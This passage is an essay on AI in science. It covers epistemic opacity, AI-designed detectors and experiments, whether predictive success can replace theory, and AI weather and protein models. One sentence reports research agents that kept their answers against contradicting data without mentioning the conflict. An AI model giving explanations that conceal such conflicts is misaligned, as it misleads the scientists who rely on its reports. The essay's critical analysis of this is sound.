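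## When the route to a result cannot be followed

Chemists could dispute the A-Lab's claims because they could analyse its diffraction patterns themselves. In other cases nobody can retrace how a machine reached its result, and much of the worry about AI in science depends on this epistemic opacity. But a system can be opaque in several ways, and only some of them are reasons to doubt its results.

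### Opaque to whom, and when

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a given time if and only if X does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if and only if X cannot know all of them, "given the nature of X". An agent is anyone or anything that can know things, and an element is relevant if it matters to whether the result is right.

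Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time as well as the process. A student may find a proof opaque in October and clear in June. Even the list of relevant elements can vary, since one mathematician may think a step essential to a proof while another finds it too trivial to mention. Some opacity comes from secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to understand, but its owners keep the details secret. Publishing them would remove that kind of opacity, but publication does little for a process that is too complex for anyone to follow.

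Humphreys considered most processes in computational science essentially opaque, because no group of people could in practice reproduce them. A clerk could do the billion additions that a computer does in a second, but at one addition a second the work would take about 32 years. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) reads the impossibility as practical rather than logical. It depends on limited time, money and computing power, so better tools for analysing programs can reduce the opacity. Humphreys accepted that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians found a formula that solved its equations directly. The speed of computers does not establish the much stronger claim that people could never overcome some kinds of opacity, however long they tried.

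### The algorithm, the code and the run

In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person can know about a program. As Doboszewski and Elder summarise her account, these are how the algorithm works as a whole, how the code carries it out, and how the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. A person can know one without the others. In 1994, for example, the mathematician Thomas Nicely got wrong answers from a sound program because Intel had left entries out of a table that its Pentium chip used for division. He could not have found the fault by studying only the algorithm and the code.

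A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure changes little by little to reduce the network's errors. Engineers write the training code, and they can record the data and hardware and print out every weight. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, points out that a neural network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But nobody wrote the rule the trained network uses to turn inputs into outputs. That rule developed during training, and reading the weights does not reveal it in terms a scientist could use.

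Humphreys later called the opacity of neural networks "representational". Ratti explains that this opacity matters to scientists because they can rarely say why the features a network constructs belong in their field. They can do so when they choose the features themselves, such as the width of a tumour. If a company released a model's weights and code, outsiders could rerun the model and confirm its outputs, but they might still not know which features it had learned to detect.

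### Routes, results and grounds

Creel's distinctions concern the process that produces a result, but the result itself and the reasons for accepting it may also be hard to understand. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. According to a well-known story, he did the multiplication on a blackboard without saying a word. His audience did not know how he had found the two factors, but they understood the result and could check it by arithmetic.

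Computer-designed physics experiments are a harder test, because the results can be baffling too. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Krenn's group used software to look for the best way to perform entanglement swapping, a procedure physicists proposed in the early 1990s. The procedure starts with two separate pairs of entangled photons. A joint measurement on one photon from each pair leaves the other two entangled, although they have never interacted. The software began with a general description that covered many possible experiments, then adjusted it until the predicted output matched the target.

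The design looked nothing like the original, and Krenn was convinced that it was wrong. But a separate mathematical analysis by his group showed that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University reported building it successfully. The software had used an idea from another area of optics to find a simpler arrangement, and the researchers could establish all of this without retracing its search.

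The way software presents a design also affects how hard it is to understand. Scientific American reports that Krenn and his colleagues needed days or weeks to understand the output of MELVIN, an early program, but could understand the output of its successor, THESEUS, almost immediately.

Each LIGO gravitational-wave detector in the United States uses lasers to measure two arms four kilometres long. A passing wave changes their relative length by less than the width of a proton. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, looked for better ways to arrange the lasers, mirrors and beam splitters in such detectors. Physical Review X published the paper in 2025.

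Even ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, too many to try one by one, so the team built a simulated grid in which each cell holds a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so a computer can move from one layout to another by gradually changing numbers such as a mirror's transparency. The largest grid had 463 of these numbers. A program called Urania started from thousands of settings, many of them random, and repeatedly adjusted the numbers to improve the simulated sensitivity. It also removed parts that made no difference.

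Krenn and colleagues call this artificial intelligence, but the search that produced the designs used a standard optimisation method from 1970, not a neural network. In Creel's terms, people knew the algorithm and the code but could not follow the run, which took about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

In simulation, more than 50 of the designs beat Voyager, a planned upgrade to LIGO, even after the team tuned Voyager's settings for each kind of signal. The best design for studying the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should detect about 69 times as many of these events.

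Understanding the designs took much longer than scoring them. Rana Adhikari, a LIGO physicist and co-author, told Quanta Magazine that the early outputs were "really not comprehensible by people". The team removed more parts by hand and spent months working out what the rest did. One design sends light around an extra three-kilometre ring before the light reaches the detector. Adhikari's group realised that the ring probably used ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

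The physicists found such an explanation for the design for detecting supernovae. It includes mirrors that weigh only ten grams, so the laser can push them. The physicists reran the simulation with infinitely heavy mirrors, which light cannot move. With movable mirrors, the signal was about a thousand times stronger, while the noise was only slightly higher. The pressure of the light was therefore amplifying the signal, which the team could relate to a known effect called an optical spring.

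The team explained three designs in this detail but did not understand others. To simplify the neutron-star design, the physicists accepted half the original's sensitivity, which meant the detector could observe only about an eighth as much space. An observatory that used only designs its staff could explain might therefore miss most of the events it was built to find.

### Why an opaque route may do no harm

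Duede uses the old distinction between discovery and justification to argue that a neural network's opacity is often harmless. Scientists can use a network to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, then justify those ideas without it. The justification does not rely on how the network works, so not knowing this does not weaken the conclusion. Duede thinks philosophers have been too pessimistic about AI because they have paid too little attention to how scientists use it.

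His first example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe a knot partly by geometric measurements and partly by algebraic quantities, including a number called the signature. Researchers suspected that the two kinds of description were connected but did not know precisely how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. They then found that three of the measurements had the most effect on its predictions.

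From these three quantities the mathematicians defined a new one, the natural slope, and guessed how it related to the signature. They found counterexamples to their first guess, revised it, and proved that every knot K of a large class, the hyperbolic knots, satisfies

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)^(−3)

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, and vol and inj are two further geometric properties. The signature is about half the slope, and the geometry limits the error. The proof does not depend on the network, so it would be just as valid if the network had been right by luck.

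One objection is that the mathematicians did look inside the network when they measured which inputs mattered. Duede replies that they knew what all the inputs were, and could have found the important ones more slowly by trying different combinations.

In Duede's second example, which needs no such step, seismologists trained a network to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.85, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. They compared the network's maps with maps of known physical quantities and found that three quantities theorists had overlooked, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in its predictions. Duede argues that a theory revised in this way is supported by physics and by its own predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's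 score with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers. This supports Duede's point that the finding does not depend on the network, but it also suggests that the seismologists never needed an opaque model.

### When the output is the evidence

Duede's argument does not apply when scientists treat a network's output as the finding, as in his own example of protein folding. Suppose a biologist uses a predicted structure for a protein that nobody has examined in a laboratory. She believes the structure because the network produced it, so she cannot set aside how the network works, as the knot theorists could. If she later confirms the structure with X-rays, the prediction becomes a useful lead. The same output can therefore be harmless in one study and a problem in another. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) ask when AI is an exploratory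 tool and when it is part of the chain of evidence. The answer depends on what other support a scientist could offer if someone challenged the result.

In some fields, scientists have little besides the route to a result by which to judge it. The Event Horizon Telescope, which made the first image of a black hole's shadow, combines radio dishes around the world. Because the dishes are few and far apart, many very different images fit the same data, so imaging programs have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. A neural network trained on simulated black holes could fill the gaps in the data faster. But if it produced a bright ring, astronomers would need a way to tell whether the ring came from the observations or from the simulations.

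Doboszewski and Elder think this problem is manageable. They would allow opaque methods in black-hole imaging, but only where other methods provide an independent check, and in that case they see little need to explain how the network works. Duede is less optimistic because he thinks a good record on test data usually falls short of what a scientific field demands. Doboszewski and Elder have the better argument where several methods with different weaknesses agree, because their agreement would be hard to explain if all were wrong. They are more worried about the simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Modellers do not fully understand these simulations, and a network could inherit their faults.

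Independent checks take time, though, and astronomers are interested in machine learning mainly because it is fast. The collaboration published an image from its 2017 data in 2019, but did not publish one from its 2018 data until 2024. If slower methods had to confirm every image, the network would save little time. Astronomers could check only a sample, but they would learn little from it about an object unlike any in the sample, which is the kind they would most like to discover.

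Independence can also fail in less obvious ways. Krenn and colleagues used Finesse, an established detector simulator, both to guide the search and to score the designs. When they calculated sensitivity at too few frequencies, Urania produced designs with very narrow peaks at exactly those frequencies. These designs scored well but would have made poor detectors. The team fixed this by calculating sensitivity at 100 frequencies. In general, a powerful search for high scores will find errors in the scoring as well as good designs. A second simulator that played no part in the search would be a stronger check, and a working detector would be stronger still.

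The scoring was incomplete in other ways. The simplified designs had unacceptable thermal noise, so the team had to optimise them again with longer minimum distances between mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, the research group's own account, says that the model still omits several kinds of noise, such as the thermal motion of the mirrors' suspensions, and that adding them may change which designs are best. The case for the detectors is therefore weaker than that for the entanglement experiment, which has been built.

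The simulator itself could become opaque. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks to imitate the simulator and save computing time. This is sensible if someone reruns the final designs on the original simulator. Otherwise, people would be relying on a network they do not understand to evaluate designs they do not understand either. In *ADAPT for Science* (2026), by contrast, AI agents search for detector designs while the simulator's noise coefficients stay fixed, so the agents cannot improve their scores by changing the physics.

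### People and instruments are opaque too

A natural objection is that science has always relied on opaque things. A writer on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) points out that people have long recognised processes whose beginning and end they can see but whose middle they cannot, including many in their own brains. Biologists used microscopes successfully without knowing much optics. Large collaborations are opaque too, and *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) describes building the next detectors as "a superhuman task, even for large collaborations".

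The objection succeeds against anyone who would reject a result merely because its origin is opaque, since that rule would also exclude most scientific instruments and every scientist. But people have specific reasons for trusting instruments and scientists. The philosopher Ian Hacking described how technicians draw a grid with labelled squares, shrink it photographically until it is invisible, and look at it through a microscope. They see the same grid, and they know what is there because they made it. A microscope also does much the same job each time, so its success on known objects is good evidence that it will work on unknown ones.

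In a collaboration, somebody usually understands each part, even if nobody understands the whole. If the laser behaves oddly, a physicist can ask the person who built it. Nobody can answer such questions about the kind of computation Humphreys had in mind.

AI systems that reason are harder to calibrate than microscopes because their tasks vary so much. A research agent may choose a statistical test and later judge whether an anomaly matters, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the other. Ting and colleagues describe such a system as an "interlocutor" rather than just a better instrument, since people have to interpret its answers instead of reading them off a dial. They also note that astronomers once looked down on researchers who relied on simulations but now accept the practice, so attitudes to AI may change in the same way. Unlike simulations, however, AI systems can argue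 for their own conclusions.

A reasoning system can produce a fluent explanation for any answer it gives, but the explanation may not describe how it reached that answer. For instance, when agents kept their answers even though reversed biological data contradicted them, they usually did not mention the conflict. People also give false accounts of their own reasons, sometimes sincerely. Science copes by asking them for arguments that others can check. A mathematician's readers don't need to know how she thought of a proof if the proof works.

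A machine's argument can meet the same standard when every step is open to inspection. But some conclusions depend on the machine's judgement that an odd measurement is noise, or that a rival explanation is not worth testing. Any justification the machine gives comes from the same source as the judgement, so someone still has to check the measurement or test the rival explanation.

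## Whether successful prediction can stand in for tested theory

When nobody can follow how a system reached a result, people often judge the result by the accuracy of the system's earlier predictions. Anderson claimed in a 2008 essay that a record of accurate predictions is all science needs. The essay's first critics easily found mistakes in it, but the claim is harder to dismiss now because AI systems have since built far better records in biology and weather forecasting than any he could cite.

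### The argument from correlation

Scientists learn early that correlation does not establish causation. Two things can be correlated by coincidence, so a careful researcher looks for the mechanism that connects them before relying on the link. Anderson thought very large datasets remove the need for this, because statistical algorithms can find patterns without a hypothesis, and nobody has to know why a pattern holds if it is stable enough to act on. He added that theorists were already struggling, since physicists could not afford the experiments that would test their grandest ideas, and biologists kept finding that genes work in more complicated ways than their models allowed.

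Anderson's main evidence was Google, which ranked web pages, matched advertisements to readers and translated languages without a theory of any of them. His scientific example was the geneticist Craig Venter, who sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species. Venter knew almost nothing about them except that their sequences did not match any in the database. Anderson also quoted Peter Norvig, Google's research director, as saying that people can increasingly succeed without models. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) reports that Norvig denied saying this and called the statement silly.

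Venter's work is a poor example of science without theory. An unfamiliar sequence points to a new species only if organisms inherit their DNA, members of a species share most of it, and species differ from one another by more than the sequencing machine's errors. Biologists had tested these assumptions long before. Google could also check its patterns by measuring whether people clicked. Anderson's two examples support the narrower claim that people can do without an explanation where they can easily check predictions.

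### Patterns that size alone produces

Calude and Longo, a computer scientist and a mathematician, tried to refute Anderson with a proof. They begin with Van der Waerden's theorem, by which every long enough string of symbols contains the same symbol at equally spaced positions, however many different symbols are used and however many repetitions are required. For example, every string of nine 0s and 1s contains the same digit at three equally spaced positions. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no such pattern, but adding a 0 gives zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 gives ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. Ramsey's theorem extends the idea to relationships between items. Among any six people, for example, at least three all know each other or at least three are all strangers.

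These theorems hold for every string, including a record of coin tosses. A data miner who finds an event recurring at regular intervals in a huge database may therefore have found only a consequence of its size. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, and they argue that most correlations are spurious. A string with a strong regularity can be compressed, as a computer compresses a file, but very few long strings can be. The chance that a random string of 2,048 binary digits can be shortened by 13.6% is less than 1 in 10^82. Almost all large databases are therefore random, and the regularities in them are meaningless.

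The theorems guarantee that any large enough database contains some spurious patterns, but the last step doesn't show that most of the patterns a scientist finds in it are spurious. That step counts every possible string equally, whereas real databases record a world that has structure. Temperature records and photographs, for example, compress well, which typical strings almost never do.

Spurious patterns have no tendency to continue. If every fiftieth toss in a long record of coin tosses came up heads, the next toss in that series would still have an even chance of heads, so fresh data will expose the pattern as spurious. The proof therefore refutes Anderson's remark that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves", but it does not undermine the more careful practice of finding a pattern in one set of data and testing it on another.

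Calude and Longo also argue against forecasting by analogy with the past, because a system can take far too long to return to a similar state. Poincaré proved that many deterministic systems eventually return close to any earlier state, so a forecaster could in principle look up the last time things were as they are now. But suppose there are two urns, one holding 100 numbered balls and the other empty. Every second, someone picks a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. On average, the balls will all be back in the first urn after about 2^100 seconds, or three trillion times the age of the universe. The atmosphere has far more than 100 moving parts, so no archive contains a day whose weather closely matches today's everywhere.

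Calude and Longo conclude from this that nobody can reliably predict by analogy with the past. That conclusion is too strong, because AI weather models have since learned to forecast from an archive of past weather. They can presumably do so without whole days repeating because warm air rises and fronts collide somewhere on Earth every day, and a model can learn from each occasion.

### The theory that comes with the data

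Other critics pointed out that theory shapes the data before any algorithm analyzes it. *What Good is a Theory?* (Carroll, 2008), a physicist's reply, used the example of the Large Hadron Collider, then about to start up near Geneva. It would produce about 10 petabytes of data per second but store only about 15 petabytes per year, so a year's archive would hold about 1.5 seconds of output. Physicists design an automatic filter, called the trigger, to keep the collisions their theories suggest will be interesting. The rest are discarded, so nobody can later mine them for correlations.

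Theory also fills gaps in data. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces by combining observations with a physics-based model. Few instruments measure the air over the open ocean, so the physics-based model supplies much of the record there. An AI model trained on ERA5 has therefore learned partly from the equations it is supposed to replace.

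The choice of learning algorithm adds further assumptions. A 2008 reply to Anderson on the blog Earning My Turns argued that without constraints in the statistical model, the patterns it finds "would be mere coincidences". The computer scientist David Wolpert had proved a related point in 1996 with his "no free lunch" theorem. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains that if any pattern at all could have generated the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. An algorithm can succeed only by favouring some patterns over others, a tendency known as its inductive bias. AlphaFold's engineers, for instance, let it compare a protein with its evolutionary relatives, because amino acids that touch each other tend to change together over time.

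This rules out learning without any assumptions, but it weakens Anderson's argument less than his critics suggested. The assumption that nearby points behave alike is an inductive bias, but it is far from a theory of gravity or of proteins. We need experiments to find out how much a learner must assume about its particular subject.

### What a held-out test establishes

A held-out test checks a model's predictions on data that its builders kept back while making it. Someone with 100,000 labelled scans might train a model on 90,000 and score it once on the other 10,000. If the model has memorised its training scans or picked up an accidental pattern in them, it will do badly on the held-out scans. Popper would recognise this as a test, because the predictions can fail and nobody can adjust them afterwards. The hypothesis is that the model makes errors at a certain rate on cases of a certain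 kind. Machine learning therefore still tests hypotheses, although they need not be about how the world works.

How much such a test establishes can be calculated. Let p be the model's true error rate, and let q be the rate measured on n independent cases. In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound which implies that, for any margin ε,

P(|q − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.05, so the margin is ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). Since ln 40 is about 3.69, the margin with 10,000 scans is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. If the model gets 300 of the 10,000 scans wrong, its measured error rate is 3%, and the true rate lies between about 1.6% and 4.4% at 95% confidence. To halve the margin, the builders would need four times as many scans.

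The formula contains no term for how the model works, so it applies equally to a network with a billion weights, a one-line equation and an astrologer's predictions. This is the best mathematical support for the premise that people can establish that a result is reliable without following how it was reached.

The proof assumes that the cases are independent and that the builders fixed the model before looking at the cases. Ten thousand scans of 50 patients provide much less evidence than scans of 10,000 different people. Choosing the best of many models on the same test also weakens the result, though not by much if the builders report how many they tried. With 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, the margin of error rises from 1.4 to about 2.3 percentage points. That margin can become meaningless if the builders keep adjusting a model until it does well on the test.

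### When the guarantee lapses

The bound also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the test cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build or test a model and the cases people later use it on. Suppose 1% of the test scans come from an unusual machine, and the model gets all of these wrong but only 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is just under 3%, and a test on 10,000 scans will give a figure close to that. At a hospital that takes 20% of its scans on the unusual machine, the error rate will be nearly 22%. The original figure was correct for the test mixture, and testing more scans from that mixture would only make that figure more precise.

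The builders could have scored the unusual scans separately, but with only about 100 of them, the margin of error would have been 14 percentage points instead of 1.4.

Predictions can fail in a subtler way when people act on them, because doing so can change the situation. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. As Rich Caruana and colleagues recounted in 2015, one of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The model could have passed any held-out test on records from the same hospitals, but a hospital that acted on its predictions would have withdrawn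 the care that made them true. The team decided not to use its most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned the same thing without anyone being able to see it.

### Proteins and the molecules that bind to them

AlphaFold passed an unusually strict test on data it had not seen. Every two years the organisers of a competition called CASP give entrants the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants cannot tune their programs to the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry.

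AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how closely the predicted structure around it would match an experimental one. Scores above 90 are considered very high and those below 50 very low, and low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. The scores partly address the worry that good average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular prediction is right, since biologists can see which parts to doubt.

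The confidence scores are imperfect, however. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues reported in 2023 that many of AlphaFold's predictions closely matched X-ray data, but that some parts predicted with very high confidence were wrong. They recommended treating the predictions as "valuable hypotheses", and Popper would also have classed them as hypotheses.

Drug designers need to know how a protein binds a small molecule, and newer "co-folding" programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict the shapes of the two together. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether the predictions of four of these programs follow the physics of binding. On the computer, they altered the sequence of an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. First they replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts.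 The programs still placed ATP in the pocket. Then they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket, and the programs still tended to put ATP there, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

Nobody made these altered enzymes in a laboratory, so the test relies on chemical theory to show that the predictions are wrong. Theory is a safe guide where a prediction puts two atoms in the same space. The programs probably recognised the enzyme family and put ATP where it sits in other members. This works well for natural proteins but badly for deliberately altered ones. In the same year, Peter Škrinjar and colleagues tested co-folding programs on about 2,600 structures published after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell as the structures became less like those in the training data. A test set of newer structures can therefore still contain mostly familiar cases, and its average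 score will then overstate accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### Storms stronger than any on record

A conventional weather forecast calculates how the air will move from the laws of physics. AI weather models learn from past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change, in steps of six or twelve hours. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than conventional models, according to Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*. In February 2025 ECMWF began running an AI model as a regular service alongside its physics-based one. Every day, forecasters can score both against new weather that was not in the AI model's training data.

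A "gray swan" is an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the record. Waiting for enough of them to run a test would take too long, so Sun and colleagues created some by deleting strong storms from the data used to train FourCastNet, an AI weather model. From one copy of the ERA5 weather records for 1979 to 2015, they removed every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. From another copy, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each copy, using different random starting points, and tested them on all 20 Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

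Networks whose training data included strong storms forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. Networks trained without strong storms failed badly. Their storms stopped strengthening at about the intensity of the strongest ones in their training data, and when a storm was already stronger than that at the start of a forecast, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they forecast a moderate Category 3 storm, with no sign that the forecast was wrong. Yet all the networks scored about the same on ordinary weather. Tropical cyclones cover only about 0.5% of the globe in climate simulations, so failing to forecast the worst of them barely changes a model's global average score.

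Encouragingly, networks in the experiment that trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin did much better in that basin than networks that trained without any strong storms. They had therefore learned something general from storms elsewhere. A 2026 follow-up by Sun's group, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought about twice the highest rainfall in the training data for that region. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, forecast the storm eight days ahead. The researchers attribute this to the model's training on similar or heavier rain in other parts of the world, and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

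FourCastNet's forecasts also got some physics wrong. In a mature hurricane, the inward push of air pressure nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating wind. The forecasts broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, even when the network had trained on all the data. They could predict a storm's intensity reasonably well while violating one of the main laws that govern it.

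Sun and colleagues tested one model and expected others to behave similarly because they learn in similar ways. Newer models have done better in some respects. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts started from slightly different conditions to show the range of possible outcomes. Each was scored by how much probability it gave to where the storm went. Google DeepMind's FGN beat the physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. This score leaves out ensemble members in which the storm never appeared, but FGN also produced the storm more often. FGN and a second AI model still underestimated peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. But the AI models reproduced the way wind and pressure vary together in real storms, which FGN's training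 did not directly reward. Chalumeau and colleagues take this as a sign that AI models can capture physical relationships that hold well beyond ordinary weather.

The weak winds may result from the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a database of observed cyclones as well as the usual weather records. Its developers report that it can predict a storm's path over a day earlier than the best global models with the same accuracy, and that it predicts intensity better than specialised regional models. It has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it.

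AI weather models are now probably better than physics-based models at forecasting typical storms, but the evidence for physics-based models is strongest for unusual ones. Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better than conventional models overall from 2020 to 2024 but did worse on rare storms that turned suddenly, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025). In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in Science Advances that physics-based forecasts beat AI models on record-breaking extremes. Collecting more data can fix a shortage of examples of rare storms, but there is no data on storms stronger than any yet observed, which a warmer climate may produce.

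### Kepler's orbits and Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides, comets and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

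Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points along orbits in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the software found that the force the network predicted was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)),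 which does not depend on distance. The software found a different incorrect formula for each of the five samples.

A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did recover Newton's law. The transformer received only positions, and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path, so the transformer may have lacked the information it needed to compare forces across solar systems. That would not explain its failure in our own solar system, where each planet's mass stays the same and the force depends only on where the planet is.

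Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the network more stable. They then varied how many past positions the network received. When it received only the last two, its internal activity encoded Newton's gravitational force almost perfectly. When it received 100, it encoded the shape of Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well.

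The network with the long memory also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose between the two networks by accuracy alone would have picked the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need no more than that, and they found the force because they knew to look for it. Their study shows that a fairly general network can represent Newton's law with little built-in physics, but that predictive success alone was not enough to produce that result. They speculate that the Newtonian network would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

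There is some evidence that physical structure helps when a model has to rely on its own forecasts for a long time. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained networks to predict the next moment of a swinging pendulum from images, then had them forecast 400 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead. The ordinary network's typical error in the pendulum's angle was about 50 degrees, compared with about 13 degrees for a version that learned equations of motion and used them to generate its forecasts. The second version was also trained on the pendulum's accelerations, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information. Christou and colleagues also found that a network can get better at reporting a physical quantity without getting better at long forecasts. To improve those forecasts, it has to use the physics to generate the next state.

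### Which questions prediction can settle

A good enough record of prediction can show whether to rely on a forecast when new cases resemble the tested ones and the forecast does not change the outcome. Forecasts of tomorrow's weather meet both conditions, since acting on them does not change the weather. So do predictions of the shapes of most natural proteins. Prediction is also enough for choosing what to test next, since a wrong guess about a drug candidate wastes only an experiment. Given these uses, Anderson was right about more of science than his critics accepted in 2008.

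Predicting what would happen if someone acted requires a causal claim, but not necessarily a theory of the mechanism. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a drug, so any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug, and doctors can learn that it works without knowing how. But a trial tests a hypothesis about a treatment that somebody chose in advance. The pneumonia records could not have replaced a trial, however many patients they covered, unless someone had also known how doctors decided whom to treat.

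A trial or a test score is not enough to justify predictions about conditions outside the existing data. Nobody can yet test a climate model against data from 2100. To trust its forecast for that year, a scientist has to argue that whatever made the model right so far will still operate then, which is an argument about mechanisms. Theories can also fail outside their tested range, as Newton's theory of gravity did with Mercury's orbit. But a theory includes claims about what should stay the same when conditions change, so critics can question those claims directly and look for evidence against them.

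Deciding whether a new case resembles the old ones also takes theory. After Sun and colleagues removed the hurricanes from FourCastNet's training data, the data still contained many storms with very low pressure, because winter storms outside the tropics can reach the same pressures as hurricanes. Judged by pressure alone, the Category 5 hurricanes resembled storms in the training data. But the winter storms did not help the network predict the hurricanes, and meteorologists can explain why. Heat from condensing water powers a hurricane, while a winter storm draws its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air.

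## Whether some knowledge could lie beyond human concepts

Critics can question a theory only if they understand what it claims. Krenn expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a digest of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", but he also thinks that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Whether that would work depends on why people cannot understand the solutions.

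### Three obstacles

A result may be too long for anyone to read in a lifetime, even if a person could understand every step. Some computer proofs are already this long. Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?* argues that some systems are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to simulate them step by step. AI would have to do this too. A machine that predicts such a system has done more computation than people have, but it has no insight that they lack.

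A result may also use concepts that people have not yet learned. A chemist in 1700 had no concept of oxygen and could not have followed a modern explanation of rust, but could have learned to. Hall and Vold have cases like this in mind in *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns* when they suggest treating AI as a teacher of new ways to think as well as a tool.

The third possible obstacle is that a result uses concepts no human could ever learn, just as no rat could learn what a prime number is. Only this obstacle would close an inquiry to people permanently, and it would be a severe kind of essential opacity. A physicist who has studied a baffling design for six months may not be able to tell which of the three obstacles she faces, so philosophers have argued about unlearnable concepts mostly from general principles.

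### Other senses, other sciences

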